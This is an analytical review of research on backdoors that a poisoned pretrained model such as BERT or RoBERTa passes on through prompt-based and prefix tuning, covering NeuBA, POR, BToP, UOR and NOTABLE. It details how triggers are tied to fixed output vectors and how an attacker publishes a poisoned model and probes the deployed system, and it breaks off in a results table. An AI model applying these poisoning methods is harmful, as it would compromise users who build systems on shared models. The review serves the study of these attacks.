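# Inherited backdoors in prompt-tuned and prefix-tuned language models

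## Prompt-based adaptation and the threat of a poisoned pretrained model

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned general patterns of text from a large corpus and can be adapted to specific tasks, such as sorting reviews or filtering spam. Training one takes a great deal of text and computing, so most users download a model from a public hub such as Hugging Face and use it as the backbone of their own system. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare word. If the publisher planted a backdoor in the backbone, the user's system can inherit it even if the user's own training data has not been tampered with.

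Whether the backdoor survives depends partly on how the user adapts the backbone. The older method retrains every weight. Lighter methods, which spread from about 2020, recast the task as filling in a blank, or leave the backbone unchanged and train only a short series of added numbers, called a prompt or prefix. Most measurements of inherited backdoors under these methods date from 2022 to 2024 and concern BERT and RoBERTa, models from 2018 and 2019. Even their large versions, with 335 and 355 million weights, are small by present standards.

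### One review, five adaptations

*P-Tuning v2* (2021), by Liu, Ji and colleagues, uses the review "Amazing movie!" as an example. Suppose a user wants to label such reviews as positive or negative. Whatever adaptation method the user chooses, the backbone first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention mechanism updates the vector at every position by mixing in information from the other positions. The last layer outputs one vector per position, with 1,024 numbers in RoBERTa-large.

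BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained to predict masked words. Training replaces some words in a sentence with a mask marker, and the network uses its output vector at each masked position to assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary.

*Full fine-tuning with a classifier head* does not use this word-guessing ability. The user places a special marker at the start of the review and treats the output vector at that marker, *h*, as a summary of the whole text. A small new layer, the classifier head, turns the summary into class probabilities by computing softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* and *b* start random and softmax rescales the scores to sum to one. Training adjusts the head and all the backbone's weights together.

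*Prompt-based fine-tuning* also adjusts all the weights, but it keeps the original task of guessing a hidden word. The user puts the input text in a template with a blank. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) includes the template "It was ___." for movie reviews, which produces inputs such as "Amazing movie! It was ___." The user also picks label words, here "good" and "bad", and a verbalizer, which maps the label words to classes. If the model gives "good" a probability of 0.30 and "bad" 0.02, the prediction is positive. The other 0.68 is spread over words outside the verbalizer and is ignored. For a news task with four topics, the paper uses the label words "politics", "sports", "business" and "technology". A template need not contain any words, and the paper's "null" templates only join the text to the blank.

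Prompt-based adaptation can work with a handful of examples because the user has no randomly initialized head to train. Xu and colleagues used 16 examples per class on four of their six tasks and 64 on the two harder ones, which concerned fake reviews and fake news. They also recognized that a method that works because it stays close to pretraining may preserve whatever an attacker added during pretraining.

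A *manual prompt with no training* follows the same steps except the last. The user writes "This movie is ___" next to the review and compares "good" with "bad", but changes nothing in the model. The results then depend on the wording. In *GPT Understands, Too*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tested a BERT model on naming the country a place is in. When the blank came directly after the question "is located in which country?", the model was right 31.4% of the time. Adding "In" before the blank raised that to 51.1%.

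If one small word matters so much, it makes sense to let training find the prompt, which need not consist of real words. This is called *soft-prompt tuning*. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) represents a review of *n* tokens as a matrix with *n* rows, one embedding per row, and puts *p* more rows on top. Training adjusts only the added rows to make the correct answer more probable, while the backbone stays frozen. For the largest version of T5, a Google model with 11 billion weights, a prompt of five rows has 20,480 trainable numbers. T5 writes its answer as text, so Lester and colleagues needed no head and took the generated label as the prediction. With BERT or RoBERTa, the trained vectors replace the words of the template, and the prediction still comes from the label words at the blank.

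Soft prompts work well on very large models and much less well on small ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, Liu, Ji and colleagues measured 62.3% accuracy for a soft prompt on RoBERTa-large, against 86.9% for full fine-tuning. *Prefix tuning* closes most of that gap. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) introduced the method for text generation with GPT-2 and BART. The method also freezes the backbone, but it adds trained vectors at every layer, where the attention mechanism treats them like extra tokens. The prefix amounted to about 0.1% of the model's parameters. Liu, Ji and colleagues adapted prefix tuning to classification as P-tuning v2, which reached 84.8% on the same BoolQ test.

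Unlike the original P-tuning, P-tuning v2 drops the verbalizer and trains a new, randomly initialised classifier head along with the prefix. This change isn't necessary, since the head beat the verbalizer by at most 1.8 percentage points on four tasks with RoBERTa-large. But it matters a good deal to an attacker, because the system now takes its prediction from the marker at the start of the input instead of from the blank.

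| Method | Trained | Frozen | Source of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with a classifier head | All backbone weights and a new head | Nothing | New head, applied to the output vector at the start marker |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | All backbone weights | Nothing | Label-word probabilities at the blank |
| Soft-prompt tuning | Vectors added to the input | Whole backbone | Label-word probabilities at the blank (BERT, RoBERTa) or generated label text (T5) |
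| Prefix tuning | Vectors added at every layer; in P-tuning v2 also a new head | Whole backbone | Generated text in the original; new head in P-tuning v2 |
| Manual prompt | Nothing | Whole backbone | Label-word probabilities at the blank |

Papers use the name "P-tuning" inconsistently. In the original work on P-tuning, Liu, Zheng and colleagues froze the backbone when they tested factual recall, but on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, they trained the prompt vectors and the whole model together. Liu, Ji and colleagues froze it throughout and pointed out the difference. The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) identifies P-tuning by the trainable variables it inserts into the embedded input. *Ahead-of-Time P-Tuning* (2023) uses "P-Tuning v1" for soft-prompt tuning in general and "P-Tuning v2" for prefix tuning in general. A result for "P-tuning" is therefore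 hard to interpret without knowing whether the experimenters froze the backbone and whether they trained a new head.

### How a poisoned backbone reaches a user

The attack reaches users through the supply chain. An attacker trains an open model a little further so that a trigger produces abnormal output, then publishes the result under a plausible description. A user downloads the model, adapts it on clean data, finds that it performs normally in tests, and deploys it. The attacker then submits inputs that contain the trigger.

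Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *LMSanitator*, give the example of an attacker who publishes a backdoored model and claims to have optimised it for spam detection. A mail provider builds a filter on it. The attacker sends the filter test queries to check for the backdoor, selects a trigger that works, and puts it into a spam message. The attacker never sees the provider's training data, prompt or classifier head. Poisoning also takes little compute, since the attacker can start from someone else's model. On a single RTX 3090 graphics card, Wei and colleagues poisoned RoBERTa-base in under 25 minutes and RoBERTa-large in under 70. One copy of a frozen backbone often serves many tasks, each with its own small prompt, so a single backdoor can affect many tasks.

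Xu and colleagues concede that the attack works only if someone chooses the poisoned model. They therefore also looked for strings that cause errors in a clean RoBERTa-large, with no planted backdoor. The best set of these strings succeeded 49.9% of the time on average across six tasks, compared with 99.5% for planted triggers. An attacker who gets a poisoned model adopted is thus much more effective than one who can only manipulate inputs.

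Backdoors in a backbone come in two kinds. With a task-specific backdoor the attacker knows the task in advance and trains the model to answer a triggered input with a chosen label, for example "not spam". This requires the user's data or something like it. With a task-agnostic backdoor the attacker knows neither the task nor the labels, and instead trains the backbone to produce a fixed internal output, a predefined vector, whenever the trigger is present. The user's own training then unwittingly attaches that vector to some label. The attacker cannot tell beforehand which label it will be, and so plants several triggers with different vectors in the hope that at least one lands where it is useful. Both Xu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues planted six. (Some other attacks hide the backdoor in a trained prompt, which helps only if the victim adopts the attacker's prompt as well.)

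The attacker's main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier as it trains on something new. Forgetting is usually unwanted. Liu, Zheng and colleagues suggested it as a reason why a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights recalled 44.9% of a set of facts after fine-tuning but 54.4% with a trained prompt and a frozen backbone. Forgetting can help a user with a poisoned model, but not reliably. Clean training data contain no triggers, so training never corrects the backdoor directly and can only weaken it as a side effect of changing the weights. If the backbone's weights are frozen, the backdoor cannot be weakened there.

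How long a backdoor lasts also depends on how the attacker plants it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that later fine-tuning easily overwrites backdoors from poisoned training data, while those planted by directly manipulating the weights last longer. In the paper's own tests, however, weight-editing backdoors that had worked on earlier models lost effectiveness on modern open ones. That result does not necessarily apply to frozen backbones, because Li and colleagues count prefix tuning as a form of fine-tuning, and weight editing is a different technique from training a model to emit a predefined vector.

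### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers evaluate an attack with two numbers. One is clean accuracy, the system's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. If it is close to the clean accuracy of the same system built on a clean backbone, ordinary testing will not expose the backdoor. On fake-review detection, Xu and colleagues measured 83.8% with the poisoned backbone and 85.9% with the clean one. Most of the differences that Wei and colleagues found were below one percentage point, but there were exceptions. When they used soft-prompt tuning on RoBERTa-large to predict star ratings, accuracy was 60.8% with a clean backbone and 49.9% with a poisoned one, a drop that a careful user might notice.

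The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack works, so it depends on the definition of success. Xu and colleagues take the examples that the system classifies correctly, insert each of the six triggers in turn, and record a success if any of them changes the prediction. Wei and colleagues also try all six triggers and count any wrong class as a success.

The any-of-six rule can give a much higher attack success rate than any single trigger achieves. Suppose a system classifies six reviews correctly, and each of the six triggers flips only one of them, a different one each time. The attack success rate is then 100%, although each trigger alone succeeds on one review in six, or 17%.

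Aiming for a particular label is harder still. Suppose the user's training attaches each trigger at random to one of four news topics. An attacker with one trigger who wants a political story classified as sports has a one-in-four chance. With six independent triggers, the chance that at least one leads to "sports" is 1 − (3/4)⁶, or about 82%. If any wrong topic will do, the chance is 1 − (1/4)⁶, or about 99.98%, which is the figure that matches the usual definition of success.

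Which measure is fair depends on how many attempts the attacker has. Someone who can query the system freely can try six versions of a message and use the one that works, whereas someone with a single attempt needs a trigger whose effect is known and consistent. Wei and colleagues reported both measures in one experiment, using an attack modified to evade their detector. At one setting, at least one trigger worked on 78% of inputs, but a given trigger produced its corresponding label only 38% of the time. The gap can also be negligible, as at a milder setting, where the figures were 100% and 99%. Even the stricter measure does not show that the attacker got a label of their choice, because the system itself determined which label corresponded to each trigger.

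Attack success rates can also be above zero without a backdoor. Xu and colleagues inserted random words into the inputs of systems built on a clean backbone, again counting a success if any string in a set of three changed the prediction. Three-word strings succeeded on 4% to 21% of examples, depending on the task, and five-word strings on 6% to 33%. The rate for single random words may well be lower, but a modest attack success rate is weak evidence of a working backdoor without a random-word comparison.

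The meaning of an attack success rate also depends on clean accuracy. On RTE, a two-class task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Wei and colleagues reported a 100% attack success rate for soft-prompt tuning of BERT-base, but the system's clean accuracy was 55%, hardly better than guessing. Their definition of attack success, as written, does not exclude inputs that the system already got wrong, so nearly half of the reported successes would have counted without a trigger.

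## How a trigger is tied to a fixed internal vector

A task-agnostic attack works because any classifier the user adds takes the backbone's output vectors as input. If every text with the trigger produces the same vector, every such text gets the same label, whichever label that turns out to be.

### One loss for the trigger and one for clean text

Wei and colleagues write the main attacks of this kind as one optimisation problem. Let *f*(*x*; θ) be the output vector that a backbone with weights θ produces for a clean text *x*. Let *x*′ be a text with a trigger inserted, and *v* the predefined vector for that trigger. The attacker looks for weights that minimise

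λ₁ · average of *L*₁(*f*(*x*′; θ), *v*) + λ₂ · average of *L*₂(*f*(*x*; θ))

The first loss, *L*₁, is the distance between the model's output for a triggered text and the predefined vector. The second, *L*₂, grows when the model departs from its normal behaviour on clean text. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two losses. Neither loss uses labels, so the attacker needs only unlabelled text, such as Wikipedia articles.

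The attacker needs the second loss because a backbone that produced *v* for every text would minimize the first loss but be useless to the victim.

*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack of this type called NeuBA, short for neuron-level backdoor attack. It fixes the vector that the user will pass to a linear classifier, which in BERT is the vector at the start marker. NeuBA preserves clean behaviour by continuing the original pretraining, so the model still predicts masked words in clean sentences while it learns the triggers.

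The POR attack in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) preserves clean behaviour differently. POR stands for "predefined output representation", the paper's term for a predefined vector. The attack makes two copies of the backbone and freezes one as a reference. On clean text, the loss penalises any difference between the two copies at every position. On triggered text, it pulls the start marker's vector towards *v* and keeps all other positions close to the reference.

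Both attacks suit models to which the user adds a classifier head. Prompt-based fine-tuning instead takes the prediction from the mask marker, so Xu and colleagues' attack, BToP (Backdoor Triggers on Prompt-based Learning), adapts NeuBA by pulling the output vector at that marker towards *v*. It also continues the masked-word training on clean text.

The attacker thus has to guess which position the user will read, but can plant triggers for more than one possibility. Some systems average the output vectors of all positions instead of using the start marker's vector. Shen and colleagues poisoned a BERT model with one trigger for the average and another for the start marker, and both worked after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews. For tasks that label every word, they made the trigger fix the output vectors at all positions. When the task was to find names of people, places and organisations,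 inserting one trigger cut accuracy on the names from 98.47% to zero, mostly because the system no longer recognised them as names.

### What the poisoned network learns

Wei and colleagues illustrated the effect with 200 sentences from SST-2, a set of movie reviews. A backbone poisoned with POR produced scattered output vectors for the clean sentences. When they inserted the same trigger into every sentence, the vectors clustered at almost a single point.

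Shen and colleagues looked for the part of the network that ties the trigger to the fixed vector. They swapped the embedding layers of a poisoned BERT and a clean one, then compared outputs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. On triggered text, poisoned attention layers with clean embeddings gave an output with a similarity of 1.00 to that of the fully poisoned model, while clean attention layers with poisoned embeddings gave one with a similarity of −0.02. The backdoor is therefore in the layers above the embeddings. In an example sentence, attention from the start marker to the trigger was strong in the poisoned model from the seventh of the twelve layers onwards, but very weak in the clean model.

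The number of trigger copies in each poisoned training text can also affect how many are needed to activate the backdoor. Shen and colleagues measured how many insertions it took to change a prediction after fine-tuning. Backbones poisoned with three copies of the trigger in each training text needed 1.16 on average, and those poisoned with nine needed 10.09.

This may explain an apparent disagreement about which words make good triggers. Zhang and colleagues recommend rare words, since a user's training can disturb a trigger that occurs in its data. When they used words from the fine-tuning data as triggers, the attack success rate on a spam task fell below 20%. Shen and colleagues, however, found that "the" worked well, needing 1.72 insertions on average, although it occurred some 40,000 times in the fine-tuning data. They had trained with five copies of the trigger per text, and a few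 ordinary uses of "the" did not set off the backdoor. Relevance to the task harmed their triggers more. A user's training changes the words that matter to the task and leaves many others nearly unchanged. In sentiment analysis, "bad" needed 14.8 insertions, against 2.13 for the neutral word "can".

### Why attackers plant several vectors

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same poisoned BERT five times, changing only the random seed, and the label that a given trigger produced varied from run to run. To have a choice of labels, an attacker must plant vectors that are likely to fall into different classes.

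Shen and colleagues explain that pairing a vector *v* with its opposite can give the attacker a trigger for each class. A linear classifier for two classes decides by the sign of *w*·*v* + *b*, where *w* is the difference between the classes' weight vectors and *b* the difference between their constants. The attacker controls only *v*. Replacing *v* with −*v* changes the score to −*w*·*v* + *b*, which has the opposite sign whenever *w*·*v* is larger in absolute value than *b*. If *w*·*v* is 3 and *b* is 0.5, the scores are 3.5 and −2.5, so the two vectors trigger different classes. If *w*·*v* is only 0.3, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, and both vectors trigger the same class.

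So an opposite pair fails when *v* happens to be almost perpendicular to *w*. A second pair close to the first would probably fail too, but a pair in a perpendicular direction is a fresh attempt, because knowing how *w* lines up with one direction says little about how it lines up with the other. BToP's six vectors follow this pattern. Xu and colleagues took every arrangement of two 1s and two −1s:

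- (−1, −1, 1, 1) and its opposite (1, 1, −1, −1)
- (−1, 1, −1, 1) and its opposite (1, −1, 1, −1)
- (−1, 1, 1, −1) and its opposite (1, −1, −1, 1)

Xu and colleagues repeated each arrangement 256 times to fill the 1,024 numbers of a RoBERTa-large output vector. Any two of the six resulting vectors are either opposite or perpendicular. They do not derive this choice. The linear argument fits BToP only roughly, because RoBERTa passes the mask vector through a nonlinear layer before it scores words.

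The spacing between vectors matters more when there are more than two classes. Shen and colleagues compared two schemes that divide the vector into blocks filled with either 1 or −1. POR-1 starts with all blocks at −1 and switches them to 1 one at a time, so eight blocks give nine vectors. Neighbouring vectors differ in only one block and have a cosine similarity of 0.75. POR-2 uses every combination of signs across three blocks, which gives eight vectors at the corners of a cube. No two of these have a similarity above one third.

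They poisoned and fine-tuned BERT ten times with each scheme and counted the share of labels that at least one trigger reached. On AG News, which has four topics, POR-1 reached 75% of the labels and POR-2 reached 95%. On a YouTube dataset with nine classes, POR-1 reached 45.6% and POR-2 reached 67.8%. Doubling the number of triggers raised these shares to 58% and 82%.

Shen and colleagues took this as support for their view that the regions of different classes are spread evenly through the output space, but a comparison with chance suggests a weaker conclusion. Eight triggers landing on labels at random would cover an average of 90% of four labels and 61% of nine, and sixteen would cover 85% of nine. POR-2 is close to these values, while POR-1 falls well below them. POR-2 may help mainly because it avoids near-duplicate vectors, and neither scheme can guarantee a particular label.

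Placing the vectors far apart does not guarantee that the triggers cover all the classes either. Zhang and colleagues also attacked image classifiers. In a model with batch normalisation (a common way of rescaling values between layers), all of NeuBA's triggers led to the same class in two of three tasks.

Having several triggers also protects the attacker if one fails. Zhang and colleagues reported success rates of 91.9% to 100% for NeuBA on BERT and RoBERTa across three two-class tasks, but they took the best rate for each label. When Shen and colleagues tested the poisoned BERT that Zhang's group had published, one of its six triggers succeeded 98.7% of the time, but all six averaged 31.0%. The POR triggers that Shen's group designed averaged 78.3% in the same comparison. As with the any-of-six rule, the best rate matters only to an attacker who can try several triggers.

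### The BToP experiment

Xu and colleagues tested whether a trigger stays tied to its vector after prompt-based fine-tuning. They poisoned RoBERTa-large on general text and then adapted it to six tasks: detecting fake reviews, fake news and hate speech, judging sentiment in two sets of movie reviews, and sorting AG News stories by topic. They used four templates for each task, two with words and two null. Each pair had one template with the blank before the text and one with the blank after it.

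The attack success rate, averaged over the templates, ranged from 98.1% on one of the movie-review sets to 100% on AG News. The attacker had used neither the templates nor the tasks during poisoning. In the adapted systems, the mask vectors for texts with a trigger still formed a group clearly separate from those for clean texts, so the user's training had not undone the link between the trigger and its vector.

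Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 128 examples per class, instead of the 16 used for most tasks, and the success rates changed little. When Shen and colleagues used full fine-tuning with a classifier head, most POR triggers weakened only once the user had 128,000 training examples, and the attack stopped working at 512,000. The two experiments differ in model, method and attack, but they suggest that 128 examples per class is far too few to show where a backdoor begins to fade.

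All the backbone's weights were free to change in the BToP experiment, so it is evidence about prompt-based fine-tuning, not soft-prompt or prefix tuning. Wei and colleagues make the same distinction when describing how their own experiments differ.

These success rates also follow the any-of-six rule, and five of the six tasks have only two classes. If one trigger always produces "good" and its opposite always produces "bad", every correctly classified review has a trigger that flips it. The attack success rate is then 100%, although each trigger alone flips only about half of a balanced test set. On AG News, two triggers that lead to two different topics are enough for 100%, even if no trigger reaches the other two topics. A rate near 100% therefore shows that the triggers override the text and do not all lead to the same label, but not that the attacker can reach every label.

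### UOR: letting training place the vectors

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) made label coverage the goal in *UOR* (short for "uniform and universal output representations"). They argue that vectors chosen by hand may be poorly placed for a particular backbone, and that the attacker should use training to place them.

UOR replaces the first loss with a contrastive one, which compares texts with each other instead of with a fixed target. Du and colleagues sort the training texts into groups, one for each trigger and one for clean text. For a text with output vector *z*, the loss for each partner *p* from the same group is

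−log [ exp(*z*·*z*ₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(*z*·*z*ₐ/τ) ]

The sum in the denominator runs over all other texts in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss falls when the vectors of texts with the same trigger move closer together and those of texts from different groups move apart.

A small example shows why this spreads the groups out. With vectors of length one and τ set to 0.5, the loss compares a text's vector *z* with the vectors of one partner and two texts from two other groups. If all three are equally similar to *z*, the loss is log 3, or 1.10. If the partner's vector coincides with *z* and the other two are perpendicular to it, the loss drops to 0.24. If the partner's vector still coincides with *z* but the three groups are 120 degrees apart, as far apart as three directions can be, it drops to 0.09. Training therefore pushes the groups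 past perpendicular to a spacing that suits the number of triggers.

The second loss, which resembles POR's, keeps the output for each clean text close to the output of a clean copy of the backbone. In a further variant, Du and colleagues also search for the triggers. Before the poisoning starts, they choose the rare words they estimate would lower the contrastive loss most, because changing a trigger later would lose what the model had learned about the old one.

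They measure coverage with a label score, which takes the success rate of the best trigger for each label and averages these rates over all labels. A label that no trigger reaches counts as zero. This is stricter than the any-of-six rule. For example, when they fine-tuned a BERT poisoned with POR-1 on the SST-2 reviews, the average trigger succeeded 84% of the time, but the label score was 50% because every trigger led to the same one of the two labels.

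The table gives the average label scores on BERT over eleven classification tasks. The column names are those of the paper.

| Attack | Fine-tuning | "P-tuning" | "Prompt-tuning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean backbone) | 3.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| NeuBA | 22.8% | 15.1% | 17.2% |
| POR-1 | 35.4% | 46.0% | 49.6% |
| POR-2 | 48.0% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
| UOR, triggers chosen by hand | 68.8% | 59.2% | 81.1% |
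| UOR, triggers found by search | 83.6% | 67.7% | 81.9% |

UOR has the highest average under all three adaptation methods. Searching for triggers helps a good deal under fine-tuning but very little under prompt-tuning. Almost all of these averages match the paper's single-task results only if each of the 50 labels counts equally, so the two tasks with ten and fourteen labels, where coverage is hardest, make up nearly half of the score. (By that calculation, the last figure in the table should be 83.3%.) On DBpedia, the task with fourteen labels, Du and colleagues planted 15 triggers. The searched triggers reached a success rate of at least 90% on about nine labels under fine-tuning, seven under p-tuning and eight under prompt-tuning.

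There is reason for caution about the NeuBA row. Du and colleagues trained their own version of that attack and got a label score of 7% on SST-2 with fine-tuning, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported 93% and 100% for the two labels. The groups measured success slightly differently, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. The attack may depend heavily on how thoroughly the attacker trains it.

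It is also unclear what the two prompt columns represent. The paper's introduction lists "prompt-based fine-tuning" where its experiments list "p-tuning", and the paper does not state which weights stayed frozen under either prompt method. With a clean backbone, p-tuning reached 94.5% accuracy on AG News, fine-tuning 94.1% and prompt-tuning 91.3%. On five-star Yelp reviews, the figures were 63.5%, 65.0% and 56.5%, respectively. These results would be consistent with p-tuning training all the weights and prompt-tuning leaving the backbone frozen, but other differences in training could also produce them.

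The paper also does not state which position the prompt-tuned systems read to make their predictions. UOR ties its triggers to the start marker in classification tasks, as POR does. If the systems read the blank, POR should have done poorly, because its loss keeps the other positions close to normal, but it scored 65.6% with its better set of vectors. The systems may have used a classifier at the start marker, or the backdoor may have spread to the blank despite the loss. If they used a classifier, these results would be less relevant to users who rely on label words.

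Under prompt-tuning, the backdoor also lowered clean accuracy on movie reviews with five sentiment classes, from 47.4% with a clean backbone to 39.6% with UOR and searched triggers. Under p-tuning, the poisoned backbone did better than the clean one on the same task, at 51.8% against 47.4%. A user comparing several backbones might therefore notice a problem under prompt-tuning but not under p-tuning.

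## How label words and verbalizers turn the trigger into a prediction

A poisoned backbone gives the user's system a nearly constant output vector *h* at the mask marker. The system scores the label words to turn *h* into a prediction of "positive" or "negative". In a simplified masked-word model, each word in the vocabulary has an output vector *e* and a constant *c*, and its score is *e*·*h* + *c*. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

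The review can affect the scores only through *h*. If a trigger sets *h* to the predefined vector *v* regardless of the review's content, it fixes the score of every word and therefore the label.

### Two label words

With two label words, only the difference between their scores matters, because the rest of the vocabulary cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. For "good" and "bad",

log [P(good) / P(bad)] = *w*·*h* + *b*

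where *w* is the output vector of "good" minus that of "bad", and *b* is the difference between their constants. The system predicts "good" when the result is positive.

A classifier head with two classes follows the same rule, but the attacker knows more with label words, because the word vectors come with the backbone while a new head starts with random weights. An attacker who guesses the label words can calculate *w* in advance, although the user's training may shift it later. BToP doesn't use this knowledge, and its six vectors are the same whatever words the user picks.

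Two triggers with opposite vectors *v* and −*v* have scores *b* + *w*·*v* and *b* − *w*·*v*. As with a classifier head, the triggers lead to different labels exactly when these scores have opposite signs, which happens exactly when |*w*·*v*| is greater than |*b*|.

For a small example, let the output vector of "good" be (0.4, 0.3, 0, −0.1) and that of "bad" (−0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.3), with constants of 0.7 and 0.1. Then *w* is (0.5, 0.3, −0.2, −0.4) and *b* is 0.6. BToP's three opposite pairs, cut down to four numbers each, give these results:

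| *v* | *w*·*v* | Score for *v* | Score for −*v* | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.4 | 2.0 | −0.8 | "good" and "bad" |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | "good" both times |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | "good" both times |

Five of the six triggers lead to "good" and only one leads to "bad". This still gives a 100% attack success rate under the any-of-six rule, but an attacker who wants bad ratings depends on a single trigger.

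The score also indicates how close the mask vector must be to *v* for a trigger to keep its label. If the mask vector is a distance *d* from *v*, the score changes by at most *d* times the length of *w*, and that length is about 0.73 here. The trigger with a score of 2.0 therefore keeps its label as long as the distance is below 2.7, which is more than the length of *v*, while the trigger with a score of 0.2 can change label at a distance of 0.27. When the user's training changes the backbone or the word vectors, triggers with scores near zero are the most likely to switch labels.

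Real masked-word models such as BERT and RoBERTa transform the mask vector before comparing it with the word vectors. They multiply it by a matrix, pass each resulting number through a nonlinear function called GELU, and rescale the result. A fixed mask vector still gives a fixed label, because these steps take no other input from the text. But the rule about opposite pairs becomes approximate. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so opposite inputs do not produce opposite outputs.

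GELU(*x*) can be written as *x*/2 plus a second term that is the same for *x* and −*x*. The first term changes sign between the two triggers of a pair, as before, but the second stays the same, so it acts like an addition to *b*. Ignoring the rescaling and the layer's own constants, the pair reaches both labels if the part that changes sign is larger than *b* and this addition combined. The linear account can therefore be wrong in either direction about whether a pair reaches both labels.

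### Four label words

With more than two classes, the system picks the label word with the highest score. If the constants are equal, *v* selects the word whose output vector has the largest product with *v*, and −*v* selects the word with the smallest. One pair therefore selects only two labels, and the next pair isn't guaranteed to select the others.

Suppose the label words for a news task have these output vectors and equal constants:

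- "politics": (4, 0, 0, 0)
- "sports": (0, 3, 0, 0)
- "business": (0, 0, 2, 0)
- "technology": (0, 0, 0, 1)

Three of BToP's six patterns begin with 1, and all three give "politics" a score of 4, higher than any other word's. Of the remaining three, (−1, 1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1) lead to "sports", while (−1, −1, 1, 1) leads to "business". No trigger leads to "technology", although all six completely override the text.

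If the system ever predicts "technology" for an ordinary story, that story's mask vector leads to "technology", so at least one such vector exists. The attacker's difficulty is that they must choose the vectors before the user chooses and trains the labels.

Du and colleagues measured such gaps on the four topics of AG News, with six triggers planted in BERT. They counted a label as covered if a trigger assigned to it succeeded at least 75% of the time. NeuBA covered none of the labels under any of the three adaptation methods. The two POR schemes covered two and three labels under fine-tuning, two each under "p-tuning", and one and three under "prompt-tuning". UOR with hand-picked triggers covered all four under every method.

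In the worst POR case, the average trigger succeeded 97.5% of the time, but the triggers could produce only one of the four topics. These attacks set the vector at the start marker instead of the mask marker, so the experiment does not test label words directly. It does involve the same problem, which is that the fixed vectors fall into too few classes.

The user's training determines which label each trigger produces, so the attacker has to query the finished system to find out. According to Du and colleagues, earlier attacks submitted the trigger alone and checked the label. They found that some backbones respond differently to a trigger on its own than to one inside a text, so they instead submitted random texts with the trigger inserted.

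### Anchor words

An attacker can also start from the label words. *NOTABLE* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2023) ties a trigger to "anchors", which are words that users are likely to choose as label words. The attack trains the backbone to fill the blank with positive words, such as "good" or "yes", whenever the trigger is present. The attacker does not specify a mask vector, so training can settle on any vector that gives the anchors high scores.

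The anchors come from two sources. Five pairs are common label words chosen by hand: yes/no, true/false, good/bad, real/fake and harmless/hate. Three of these pairs are the label words that Xu and colleagues used to test BToP on two-class tasks.

Mei and colleagues search for the remaining label words. They put texts from a labelled dataset into a template with a blank, collect the mask vectors, and train a linear classifier to predict each text's class from its mask vector. They then run the classifier on the output vector of each vocabulary word. A word scores high for a class if its vector points in the same direction as the mask vectors of that class. Mei and colleagues remove fragments that are not real words and keep the 25 highest-scoring words per class.

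Many of the words the search finds make sense, such as "admiration", "applause" and "excited" for positive and "unacceptable", "disgusting" and "abusive" for negative. Others, including "clarinet", "stallion" and "parachute" for positive and "authority" for negative, show that the search finds a direction in the model's output space that only roughly matches dictionary meaning.

This method can also work for label words that are not anchors. Suppose the user chooses "great" and "awful", whose output vectors are close to those of the anchors "good" and "bad". Then *w* for the user's pair is close to *w* for the anchor pair. The attacker has trained the trigger to produce a mask vector with a large positive *w*·*h* for the anchors, so a small change in *w* will not usually reverse the sign. The further the user's words are from the anchors, the less reliable this becomes.

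Anchors also give the attacker some control over the label, which is left to chance with predefined vectors. The attacker decides in advance to tie "cf", the default trigger, to positive anchors. Mei and colleagues therefore define success more strictly than the any-of-six rule, as the share of triggered inputs that the system wrongly assigns to the target label. When they tied the trigger to negative anchors instead, the attack succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs on SST-2 and 99.6% on IMDB, another set of movie reviews.

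The attacker's control extends only to pairs of opposite meanings. Mei and colleagues concentrated on two-class tasks, but they suggest that an attacker could cover tasks with more classes by tying several triggers to anchors of different meanings. Sorting news by topic, for example, has no positive and negative classes, so the attacker would have to guess the topics.

### Results and comparisons for NOTABLE

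Mei and colleagues planted the backdoor using product and business reviews from Yelp and passages from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, inserting the trigger into 10% of the texts. They then adapted the poisoned backbones to six other tasks: classifying sentiment in SST-2 and IMDB, detecting toxic language on Twitter, answering the yes/no questions in BoolQ, and judging whether one statement follows from another in RTE and CB. The users' training sets were fairly large, from 2,490 examples for RTE to 10,000 for BoolQ, though Mei and colleagues don't report the size for CB.

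The attack success rate was 91.3% to 100% on BERT and 90.8% to 100% on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger stayed within two percentage points of the accuracy with a clean backbone. On most tasks, a system built on a clean backbone made the same errors on 9% to 19% of triggered inputs. RTE was an exception, at 47% for BERT and 50% for DistilBERT, so about half of the attack's apparent success on that task would have occurred without a backdoor.

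The comparisons with two other attacks covered three tasks and three kinds of prompt. Manual prompts are templates written by a person, automatic prompts are sequences of real words found by a search, and continuous prompts are trained vectors. BadPrompt, the other attack in the third comparison, plants its backdoor in a system trained with a continuous prompt.

| Prompt | Attack | SST-2 | BoolQ | Twitter |
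|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (BERT) | BToP | 98.5% | 80.1% | 93.5% |
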